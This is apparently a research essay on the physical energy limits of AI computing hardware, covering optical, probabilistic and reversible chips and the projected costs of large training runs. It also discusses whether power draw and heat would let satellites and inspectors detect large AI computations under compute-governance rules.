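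*An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) reports an experiment in which an optical network recognized handwritten digits with about 99% accuracy at 3.2 photons per multiplication and over 90% at 0.64. At 3.2 photons, classifying one image took 89,400 multiplications and about 0.1 picojoules of light, less energy than an H100 uses for one FP16 operation. However, the test covered only 130 images, and the energy figure includes only the light that reached the detectors, not the laser's losses or the energy used by the electronics.

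*Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation* (2023) goes further by training networks to work with signals no stronger than the noise. But in a complete machine, the electronics use far more energy than the light. Every input needs a digital-to-analog converter and a modulator, which sets the brightness of a beam, and every output needs a detector, an amplifier and an analog-to-digital converter. If these components use 1 picojoule per number, a matrix with 100 rows and 100 columns uses 10 femtojoules per operation, and one with 1,000 of each uses 1 femtojoule. Only the second is close to the conventional ceiling. Big matrices are also hard to fit on a chip because of the size of optical components.

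All-optical networks would avoid most of the conversions by keeping the signal as light between layers. *The role of all-optical neural networks* (2023) simulates such networks and finds that they too could work with very few photons per operation when each neuron has many inputs.

The best complete systems are still less efficient than digital chips. In 2025 the company Lightmatter described in *Nature* a photonic processor that ran standard image and language networks. It did 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format on about 80 watts, of which less than 2 were laser light. That is 0.8 × 10^12 operations per joule, a little over half the H100's FP16 efficiency. The same year, Microsoft researchers projected that a large version of their analog optical computer would do 5 × 10^14 8-bit operations per joule. The machine they built handled only 256 weights at a time, and even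 the projection is less than half the conventional ceiling for 8 bits.

### Circuits that compute with noise

Some AI models need random numbers as well as arithmetic. An image generator, for example, starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Conventional chips suppress physical noise and then calculate pseudorandom numbers, while probabilistic hardware uses the noise directly.

The basic component of probabilistic hardware is usually the probabilistic bit, or p-bit, a circuit that flips randomly between 0 and 1. An input voltage sets how often it is 1. In a network of p-bits, each p-bit's neighbors determine its input voltage, so some patterns of 0s and 1s occur more often than others. Training adjusts the connections until the more frequent patterns resemble the training data. The circuit can then generate new examples by running freely.

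*An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a probabilistic chip could generate small black-and-white pictures of clothing with about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics processor. Most of the researchers work at the company Extropic. They measured only the circuit that produces random bits. They based the rest of the estimate on physical models and simulated the chip on a graphics processor.

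In their model, updating one cell takes about 2 femtojoules. With eight denoising steps, 250 rounds of updates per step and a grid of 4,900 cells, an image takes about 20 nanojoules. The comparison is fair to the graphics processor in assuming the manufacturer's peak efficiency. Two femtojoules is about 480,000 kT, so the circuit is far above the thermal minimum even though it uses thermal noise. Each cell has about 12 neighbors, so an update takes about 0.17 femtojoules per connection, against 0.21 for an FP4 operation at the conventional ceiling. The projected advantage is therefore over today's graphics processors rather than the best possible digital chip, although better transistors would presumably improve the probabilistic circuit too.

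Extropic has finished designing a larger chip, Z1, with 269,568 p-bits and a stated power below 1 watt. The company promises early access in 2027 (*From One to One Billion*, 2026), so the published results for Z1 are projections. The largest projected energy saving is in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026), which gives 0.5 microjoules for one step of a design problem on Z1 and 195 millijoules on an H100, a 390,000-fold difference. But the H100 was idle for most of that step because the problem was too small for it. The Z1 figure also excludes the energy for reading out results, and readout takes up most of the step's 7.5 milliseconds on Z1. If Z1 drew 1 watt for the whole step, the difference would be about 26-fold.

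Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) has a similar gap in its projection for language models. It estimates that running a small model partly on Z1 would take 14 to 139 times less energy per word fragment than running it on an H100, depending on how fully the H100 is used. A conventional programmable chip would do the rest of the work and use over 95% of the energy. The estimate leaves out the final step, which scores every fragment in the vocabulary. Including that step raises the energy per fragment from 0.29 to about 136 microjoules.

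The same step would bring an H100's total to between 13 and 132 microjoules, assuming GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 fragments and Extropic's own figure for the H100's efficiency. The Z1 system would then use at least as much energy as the H100. If a graphics processor did the final step instead, the combined system would save only about 30%. That step would matter less in a larger model. Extropic also found that its sparsely connected networks need about ten times as much training computation to match GPT-2.

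Precision takes a lot of energy here as well. A p-bit gives only a 0 or a 1 at a time, so the chip has to average many samples to represent a number more precisely. By Extropic's formula, each additional bit of precision takes four times as many samples, the same rule as for voltages and photons.

*Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) shows how much energy the surrounding system can add. In circuit simulations, the physical core of an image generator used about 0.11 microjoules per image. Adding a decoder, the network that turns the core's output into a picture, raised this to 5.9 microjoules when the decoder ran on in-memory hardware and to millijoules when it ran on a graphics processor.

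Normal Computing, an American company, has built two machines of a different kind. The first, described in *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023), links eight electrical oscillators like weights on springs. Noise makes the circuit's voltages fluctuate, and the way they fluctuate together gives the inverse of the matrix that describes the links. The machine could invert matrices this way, but the engineers had to add artificial noise because the natural noise was too weak. According to Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow*, adding this noise used energy, which is one reason the prototype doesn't demonstrate an energy saving.

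The second, CN101, is a digital chip. *AI Inference Needs New Hardware* (Coles, 2026) reports that one chip generated handwritten digits and six together generated small color images, but it gives no energy measurement. In *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), ARIA, the British agency that funds the work, describes a 1,000-fold gain as a target and adds that it is unclear how far the approach can scale.

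Academic work is at a similar stage. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) describes p-bits running on programmable digital chips, but the larger savings it cites depend on projected magnetic devices. Stephen Whitelam of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory simulated a noise-driven computer that would release about 100 billion times less heat than a digital network doing the same task. But he told Quanta Magazine that the designs so far are only as capable as small neural networks from around 1990.

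### What the brain shows

Supporters of new hardware often point to the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, less than 3% of an H100's rated power. Extropic calls biological intelligence proof that a better way can exist. The brain proves that a physical system can think at a human level on that little power. It is much weaker evidence about operations per joule, because nobody knows how many operations the brain's work is equivalent to.

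In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating the computation needed to match the brain. Most of his estimates fell between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second, and he thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. At the brain's 20 watts, that range corresponds to 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J, and 10^15 FLOP per second corresponds to 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J.

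The low estimate of the brain's efficiency is below the H100's. The middle estimate is about 35 times the H100's FP16 efficiency and roughly three times Rubin's in FP4. The brain matches or exceeds the conventional ceiling only near the high end of the estimates, depending on the precision its operations need, so it doesn't show that the ceiling can be passed. It also doesn't show that computers are already close to their limits, as Cannell, whose model of wires failed, used it to argue.

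A more direct measure is the energy per signal at a synapse, the connection between two neurons. The brain has around 10^14 synapses, and each passes on about one signal per second on average, give or take a factor of ten. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by 10^14 signals per second gives 200 femtojoules per signal, or about 50 million kT. That is several times the energy of one of Rubin's FP4 operations, although a synapse may do more than one multiplication. The synapse's main advantage is probably that it stores its weight where it uses it.

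The brain may also need fewer operations to learn. It uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, while 10^26 operations on H100s use at least 20 gigawatt-hours, about 5,700 times as much. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it does about 6 × 10^23 operations in those 20 years, a factor of 160 fewer. Its higher energy efficiency per operation then explains only the remaining factor of 35. The comparison is rough, because evolution gave the brain a head start and a language model learns from far more text.

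### Which designs could pass the ceiling

Analog electronic arrays have the best prospects for running trained models (inference). At 4 bits, their thermal minimum is about 1/200 of the energy of a digital operation at the ceiling, but the converters would use up most of that advantage. A 4- or 5-bit converter might take a tenth of the energy of an 8-bit one, or about 0.1 femtojoules per operation in a column of 512 weights. A chip with these converters could be about twice as efficient as the ceiling, and larger arrays or analog links between layers could raise that to perhaps ten times. MEGATRON would still have to become about 80 times more efficient to reach the ceiling's central FP4 estimate.

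Optical hardware could also pass the ceiling, but only with matrices thousands of numbers wide and much better modulators and converters. If the weights arrive as pulses of light, they are easier to change than in a crossbar, which would help with training.

Precision is the main obstacle to training for both. Developers who train in 4- or 8-bit formats still usually add up the products and store the weights with more bits, so that many small changes don't disappear in rounding. At 12 bits, an analog operation needs at least about 36 times the energy of a digital operation at the ceiling. A hybrid could do the rough multiplications in analog form and the rest digitally, but it would need more conversions between the two.

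Probabilistic chips could help run and train models that consist mostly of random sampling. Today's leading language models consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so these chips would help only if developers found competitive models based on sampling. For training the models that companies now build, reversible logic is the only alternative that avoids an energy penalty that quadruples with each added bit of precision.

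## What large computations would cost at the limits

H100s need 20 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity for 10^26 FP16 operations, which costs $2 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the conventional ceiling estimated by Ho and colleagues, the same operations would take 96 megawatt-hours (MWh) and cost about $10,000.

The table extends this comparison to other hardware and larger runs. The 10^27 column represents a current frontier run. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations, according to New York Times figures repeated in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026).

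| Hardware and format | FLOP/J | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations | 10^30 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 20 GWh, $2 million | 200 GWh, $20 million | 200,000 GWh, $20 billion |
| Rubin, FP16 | 1.7–2.2 × 10^12 | 13–16 GWh, $1.3–1.6 million | 130–160 GWh, $13–16 million | 130,000–160,000 GWh, $13–16 billion |
| Rubin, FP4 | 1.5–1.9 × 10^13 | 1.4–1.8 GWh, $140,000–180,000 | 14–18 GWh, $1.4–1.8 million | 14,000–18,000 GWh, $1.4–1.8 billion |
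| Conventional ceiling, FP16 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 96 MWh, $10,000 | 960 MWh, $96,000 | 960 GWh, $96 million |
| Conventional ceiling, FP4 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 5.9 MWh, $590 | 59 MWh, $5,900 | 59 GWh, $5.9 million |
| Forethought's estimate, 8-bit | 3 × 10^19 | 0.9 kWh, 9 cents | 9 kWh, 93 cents | 9 MWh, $930 |

The energies and costs are calculated from the efficiencies in the second column, not taken from published estimates. They include only the chips' own power and assume every chip runs at its peak rate. The ceiling is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the $10,000 could be from $2,000 to $50,000. The last row describes a largely reversible machine that nobody knows how to build.

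### From peak rates to a real training run

A real training run is far from these figures. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh. To estimate the energy, Epoch AI starts with 700 watts per chip, multiplies by 2.03 for the other equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, and then multiplies by 0.75 because chips in training draw less than their maximum power on average.

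The run took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would need 98 GWh by the method in the table. The real figure is about three times higher, partly because equipment outside the chips uses power and partly because the chips' arithmetic units were idle some of the time. If the estimates are right, the H100s achieved 57% of their peak FP16 rate, which is high for a training run. xAI's public statements about the run are vague, so the estimates of both operations and hours could be well off. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume 40%, which makes the energy 4.6 times the table's figure.

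At 4.6 times, 10^26 operations take about 90 GWh on H100s. At the ceiling they would take about 440 MWh and cost $44,000, and 10^30 operations would cost $440 million. This generously assumes that networking, storage and cooling improve as much as the chips. At Grok 4's site, the chips accounted for only about half of the electricity, even including their share of the cooling. Chips that used no energy would therefore only halve the total if nothing else there improved.

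Lower precision reduces the energy further. Changing from FP16 to FP8 halves the energy per operation on an H100, and would cut the energy at the ceiling to a quarter by the square rule that Ho and colleagues use. An 8-bit run of 10^26 operations at the ceiling would take about 110 MWh including all overheads, close to the 96 MWh in the table. The FP16 row for the ceiling is therefore a fair guide to a real 8-bit run, as long as the energy efficiency of the rest of the site improves along with that of the chips.

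### Fixed runs and frontier runs

Whether large computations stay expensive depends on what "large" means. A computation of a fixed size, such as 10^26 operations, keeps getting cheaper, and many organizations will be able to afford it well before chips reach any physical limit. The largest computation that anyone can afford does not get cheaper in the same way, because its size grows with hardware efficiency.

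The cost of a fixed run depends much more on the price of hardware than on energy. At 40% of peak, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours. At the rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour that Epoch AI used in its estimate for Grok 4, this run would cost around $140 million. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. If that continued, the same run would cost $10 million after nine or ten years. Chips that became 40% more energy-efficient each year would by then have improved about 25-fold, an eighth of the 207-fold ceiling.

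GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train and was among the largest training runs in the world when OpenAI trained it in 2022. By December 2025, the largest data center could do more than 20 runs of that size every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Lee expects a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

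For the largest runs, the useful figure is how many operations a given power supply can support. One gigawatt for a year is 3.2 × 10^16 joules. If chips ran at their peak with no overheads, this would power about 4 × 10^28 FP16 operations at H100 efficiency and 9 × 10^30 at the ceiling. Dividing by 4.6 gives more realistic totals of 10^28 and 2 × 10^30. A developer can't get around these limits by running for much longer, because better training methods keep appearing. Epoch AI argued in 2024 that, for this reason, training runs were unlikely to exceed a year.

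Berg and Ho calculated that the United States could carry out a run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027 if it consolidated its AI hardware and spent the same share of its economy on computing as it did on the Apollo program. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. At the conventional ceiling, the same run in FP16 would need about 370 megawatts for 100 days, including overheads, which a single large company could supply today. But at that efficiency, a government with 7.4 gigawatts could do 4 × 10^30 operations in the same time.

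So far developers have used better chips to do more computation, and have also used more power. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Chips that improve by 40% a year explain only a small part of that growth, and the rest comes from more chips, longer runs and lower-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts OpenAI's computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and OpenAI already plans to bring 400,000 online, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Once efficiency stopped improving, developers could do more operations in a year only by using more energy.

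### The floor that electricity sets

Ho and colleagues conclude that their ceiling on energy efficiency limits how many operations a fixed budget can buy, as long as electricity costs money. The cost of an operation consists of a share of the chip's price and the cost of the electricity used. Cheaper manufacturing could reduce the chip's share almost without limit, but the electricity cost can't fall below the price of electricity divided by the highest attainable FLOP/J. They suggest that this could make training runs beyond some size infeasible.

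At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity could buy at most about 10^22 FP16 operations, using the central estimate of the efficiency ceiling. An H100 bought at its 2023 price and run at its peak for five years does 4.7 × 10^18 operations per dollar, counting both the chip and its electricity. Even if chips were free, computing could by this estimate become at most about 2,200 times cheaper than on that H100.

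That floor is far below present prices. The price of an H100's worth of computing would have to fall from $30,000 to about $15 for the hardware to cost no more than the electricity at the ceiling. That would take 27 years if performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. Epoch AI reports that the watts consumed per dollar of chips have stayed roughly flat so far, because energy efficiency and performance per dollar have improved at about the same rate. Electricity would become the larger expense only if efficiency stalled while chips kept getting cheaper. Starting from a tenth of the hardware's cost, this would take about eight years.

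Electricity also adds relatively little to the cost of a whole site. Epoch AI estimates that one 1.1-gigawatt data center costs $35 billion. Five years of electricity at full power would add about $5 billion, or 14%.

The floor is proportional to the price of electricity, which Epoch AI puts at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour for Grok 4, a factor of 2.5. The price of an H100 also includes a large profit, and Ho and colleagues note that the cost of power is becoming comparable to the cost of making the chips. Strong competition among chip makers could therefore make electricity important much sooner than the 27-year figure suggests.

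The cost of a computation also depends on how long chips stay in use. Companies now replace working chips because newer ones are better. For the main AI chips since 2017, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI. If new chips were no better than old ones, owners would probably keep their chips until they failed. An H100 that ran for 15 years would use about $9,000 of electricity, almost a third of its purchase price.

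As electricity becomes a larger share of the cost, owners also have more reason to run chips slowly, which saves energy per operation. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes two default power settings for NVIDIA's newest chip, 1,800 and 2,300 watts. The higher setting raises a rack's power by 20% but its performance by less. Several large cloud companies and AI labs have already run earlier chips below their maximum power, partly because they were short of electricity.

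Ho and colleagues' last condition is that the industry keeps using its present kind of hardware. Reversible chips would lower the floor, but they would be economical only once hardware became cheap relative to power, which is also when the floor would start to matter. It seems best to treat the floor as firm only for conventional chips.

### How far the energy supply could grow

If chips became nearly free, the largest developers would run short of electricity before money. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year, enough to buy 400,000 GWh at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 46 gigawatts running all year, about a tenth of the average output of American power stations in 2023. At the efficiency ceiling, it would be enough for 4 × 10^32 FP16 operations.

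The time needed to build power plants already limits the pace of expansion more than the cost of power does. Berg and Ho estimate that gas plants for their 7.4-gigawatt project would cost about $8 billion, a small fraction of the spending on chips, but they cite an earlier finding that plants above 3 gigawatts have taken about five years to build. Smaller plants can be built much faster. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Ostrovsky reports that on current trends, American AI data centers could reach 100 gigawatts by 2030, not far below the 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used on average in 2025.

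In early 2025, Forethought estimated that the energy available for AI could grow roughly 300,000-fold, or five orders of magnitude, using solar power on Earth. It put AI chips at 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and assumed that their share could rise 100-fold, while solar power could raise the economy's total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Collecting all the sunlight in the solar system would add another nine orders of magnitude.

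AI has already used up part of the first factor. It drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, around 1% of the world's generation, so its share could perhaps grow another 10- to 30-fold. The larger factors are limits on what sunlight could supply, not forecasts, and building solar plants on that scale would take a very long time. A 207-fold gain in efficiency and 300,000 times the energy would together allow about 60 million times as much computation, which developers would use up in 11 years at fivefold growth a year. Using all the energy of the sun would allow 13 more years of growth at that rate. The present growth of training runs therefore has to slow within a few decades at most, unless reversible or other unconventional hardware takes over.

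These limits do not set a minimum cost for a given capability, because better algorithms reduce the number of operations it takes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 in 2025 with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's development probably took more in total when experiments are included. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, according to Epoch AI. Lower profit margins may explain some of the drop, but hardware performance per dollar improves only about 1.3-fold a year, so most of the drop must come from smaller models and better software.

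Forethought thinks that software could eventually make training about 10^12 times as efficient. It compares an assumed 10^29 operations for training GPT-6 with 10^24 for everything a human learns in a lifetime, then adds four to ten orders of magnitude for better data and better algorithms than the brain's. GPT-6 Astra actually took about 10^27 operations, so the same reasoning now gives a figure closer to 10^10. Both estimates are speculative. If a machine could learn as much as a person does in a lifetime from 10^24 operations, those operations would use about 960 kilowatt-hours at the conventional ceiling and cost less than $100, before overheads.

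## Whether power and heat would keep large computations visible

Better chips reduce the electricity a computation needs and the heat that could reveal the computation to outsiders. Proposals to govern AI through computing power depend partly on that heat. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Chips are physical objects that an authority can count or withhold, only a few companies make the most advanced ones, and large-scale AI development needs big sites that use a lot of power. In 2024 such sites held tens of thousands of chips and used up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. According to Epoch AI, the computing equipment at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site today, uses 1,246 megawatts.

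### Cooling equipment and power connections

A site that draws 100 megawatts has to get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat for as long as it runs. Chillers or cooling towers usually do this from the roof or the ground beside the building, where a satellite can photograph them. A large site also needs a substation to connect it to the grid and usually has rows of backup generators.

The larger the site, the more unusual its cooling equipment looks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites with the computing capacity of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100s, which draw roughly 10 megawatts, 1 megawatt and 100 kilowatts. The 10-megawatt site fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters, so it releases around 5 kilowatts of heat per square meter, five times the strength of full sunlight. It needs a row of cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which is rare on a building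 that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A 100-kilowatt site fits into a 12-meter container, and its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. The evidence for this figure is thin because it comes from a single image classifier, which recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the classifier's success with known sites doesn't show how many ordinary buildings it would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country.

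### Estimating a site's power from above

Epoch AI keeps a public catalog of large AI data centers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They then use the cooling equipment to estimate the power:

1. They identify the type of cooling in a high-resolution image and count the units and fans.
2. A formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts the number and size of the fans into a cooling capacity.
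3. They divide this by a small allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting, which gives the power of the computing equipment.
4. They multiply the result by 1.2 to 1.4 to get the power of the whole site.

At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow in the building's permit corresponds to about 212 megawatts. Permits also list backup generators and planned buildings, so researchers can check the images against them. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power draw to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, although errors of a factor of 2 are possible. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was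 unrealistic for a building of that size.

The catalog includes 99 sites with a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the catalog a year earlier, when it had 13 sites and covered about 15%. The rest may not be hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to the biggest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But it acknowledges that sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. Large data centers can also lack visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of AI chips and has no obvious fans outside.

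Two case studies show that satellite images can help check public information about data centers. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst followed the construction of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the analyst compared a new substation with one of known capacity and inferred that it would supply about 150 megawatts, which agreed with the local utility's figures. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much rougher, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300 megawatts.

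The study mainly covers sites above 50 to 100 megawatts whose locations were already known. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images better for tracking construction than for finding unknown sites or monitoring finished ones, because a data center looks much the same whether it is busy or idle.

Thermal images could fill part of that gap. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a British satellite company, released a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. It shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards are warm, and therefore which parts of the site are running. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the image probably dates from 2023 and that the town's best-known mine uses 700 megawatts. That is the mine's reported consumption and was not calculated from the image. Calculating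 it would be difficult because a thermal camera measures surface temperature, while most of the heat leaves as warm air or water vapor.

SatVu's next satellite, HotSat-2, began commercial operations in June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). The first images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), show oil and gas facilities. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal observation of data centers as a subject for future research. The method has been publicly shown to work on a site of hundreds of megawatts, but its lower limit is unknown. At a resolution of 3.5 meters, the 100-kilowatt container would fill only two or three pixels.

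### Power does not identify the computation

A warm chiller looks the same whether the chips behind it are training a language model, answering users' questions or mining Bitcoin. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think satellites are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Electricity records are ambiguous too, since a steady load of 10 megawatts could belong to a data center, a paper mill, a chemical plant or one of 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

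Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection only. Power monitoring can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, for example, and no published study gives its false alarm rate. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but it needed the data centers' cooperation and internal data such as network traffic and chip activity.

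In the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly expect even coarse information about a country's electricity use to help reveal undeclared data centers. Inspectors could compare a government's list of sites with what they know of its power grid. But a site's total power use reveals very little about its computations, so the researchers rely on satellites and other methods that don't need the country's cooperation only for a broad picture of its activities. Checking rules about particular computations would take cooperation, including monitoring equipment inside data centers. They judge that such rules are not verifiable today but could be after about five years of serious work.

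### The average power of a year-long run

The average power of a computation is

P = N / (η × t),

where N is the number of operations, η the efficiency in FLOP/J and t the duration. The table gives the average power of FP16 runs that last a year, about the longest a developer is likely to wait. The figures with overheads are 4.6 times higher, as in the earlier cost estimates.

| Operations | H100, chips only | H100, with overheads | Ceiling, chips only | Ceiling, with overheads |
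|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 230 kW | 1 MW | 1.1 kW | 5 kW |
| 10^26 | 2.3 MW | 10 MW | 11 kW | 50 kW |
| 10^27 | 23 MW | 100 MW | 110 kW | 500 kW |
| 10^30 | 23,000 MW | 100,000 MW | 110 MW | 500 MW |

On H100s, a run of 10^26 operations is at the limit of what satellites have reliably found. Newer chips already put it below that limit. Rubin chips using FP8 would need only 1.5 to 1.9 megawatts with the same overheads, about as much as one or two large hospitals or hotels.

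At the conventional ceiling, the chips for this run would draw 11 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of 11 American homes. If each chip drew 700 watts, as an H100 does, 16 chips running at their peak rate would be enough. Even with overheads, the site would draw half as much power as the 100-kilowatt container. Its cooling and electricity bill would not distinguish it from millions of ordinary businesses.

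A run of 10^30 operations would still be conspicuous. At the efficiency ceiling, it would draw 500 megawatts including overheads, as much as the largest cryptocurrency mines in US government records. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

How soon the smaller runs stop being visible depends on which efficiency trend continues. If efficiency rose 40% a year from the H100's level in 2022, the average power of a 10^26 run would fall from 10 megawatts to 1 megawatt in about 2029 and to 100 kilowatts in about 2036. If efficiency rose only at the recent rate for FP16 alone, 5 to 12% a year, each tenfold reduction would take at least 20 years.

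### Rules in operations and rules in watts

Most existing and proposed rules count operations. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above limits between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. As η rises, a training run at a fixed limit needs less power, so outsiders lose the ability to notice a violation. Reaching the European threshold in a year takes about a megawatt on H100s, including overheads, and would take 5 kilowatts at the ceiling.

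Reporting thresholds based on computing speed have the same problem. A US executive order, since revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second if their networks were also fast enough. H100s would use about 71 megawatts to reach that speed in FP16, while chips at the efficiency ceiling would use about 340 kilowatts.

A limit in watts would stay observable and would still restrict computation, because a site with power P and efficiency η can do at most P × η × t operations in time t. In a year, a 10-megawatt site could do at most 4.5 × 10^26 FP16 operations on H100s, or 9 × 10^28 at the efficiency ceiling. To keep the permitted computation constant, a regulator would have to lower the power limit as chips improved, until a site within the limit could be hidden among ordinary buildings.

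An inspector also has to know the chips' efficiency to use the formula. Satellite images usually give a site's power to within a factor of 1.4, but Rubin in FP8 does five to seven times as many operations per joule as an H100 in FP16. Epoch AI therefore combines its power estimates with data on which companies bought which chips. An inspector without such data would have to assume the best available hardware and the shortest number format.

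The conventional ceiling would eventually stop this drift. If ordinary digital chips can't exceed it, an inspector can be confident that no 10-megawatt site with such chips will ever do much more than 10^29 operations a year. Because the ceiling is uncertain by a factor of five, the cautious figure would be 5 × 10^29, and FP4 would allow more. This limit is loose, at hundreds of times the computation of a current frontier run. The Landauer bound doesn't provide a useful limit here. Forethought's estimate for largely reversible machines implies that 10 megawatts could support about 10^34 operations a year.

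Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, accept that any given AI capability becomes harder to detect as its power and cost fall. But they argue that the most capable models will probably still come from a few developers with very large sites, as long as more computation keeps producing better models. Their argument fits how developers have used better chips so far, but it doesn't address dangers that begin at a fixed number of operations. They recommend reviewing thresholds regularly, but a review can't make a small site easier to detect.

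### Reversible chips and other traces

Reversible hardware would further weaken the connection between computing and heat, because it reuses most of its signal energy. A machine that lost a hundredth as much energy per operation as a chip at the conventional ceiling could do 10^30 operations in a year on 1.1 megawatts, before overheads. Its heat would be harder to detect, but it would need many more chips, about 150 for each H100 in Frank's most efficient projection, which would make its hardware orders easier to notice. Vaire's test chip is still far from such savings, so this is a distant concern.

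Work spread over many small sites is also harder to see. As a precaution, Harack and colleagues assume that spreading it out would reduce efficiency only slightly, so their proposals cover small data centers too.

The main reply to both objections is that chips leave traces before anyone switches them on. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories use. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to its data center. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list other sources of evidence, including customs records, large payments, whistleblowers and inspections. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add the suppliers of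 other specialized data center equipment. None of this evidence depends directly on how much heat a computation produces.

Koopmanschap and Barten think chip tracking would hold up much better than the search for hidden sites as thresholds fall, since it follows each chip. But they note that secret chip factories would become more feasible if dangerous computations needed less advanced hardware. However, less advanced chips usually do fewer operations per joule, so relying on them would take more power and produce more heat.

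Tracking can't find chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. At their figure of about a kilowatt per H100, a million such chips would draw a gigawatt, so they could hardly all sit at one site without attracting attention. But if someone is actively hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out smaller undetected clusters, equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

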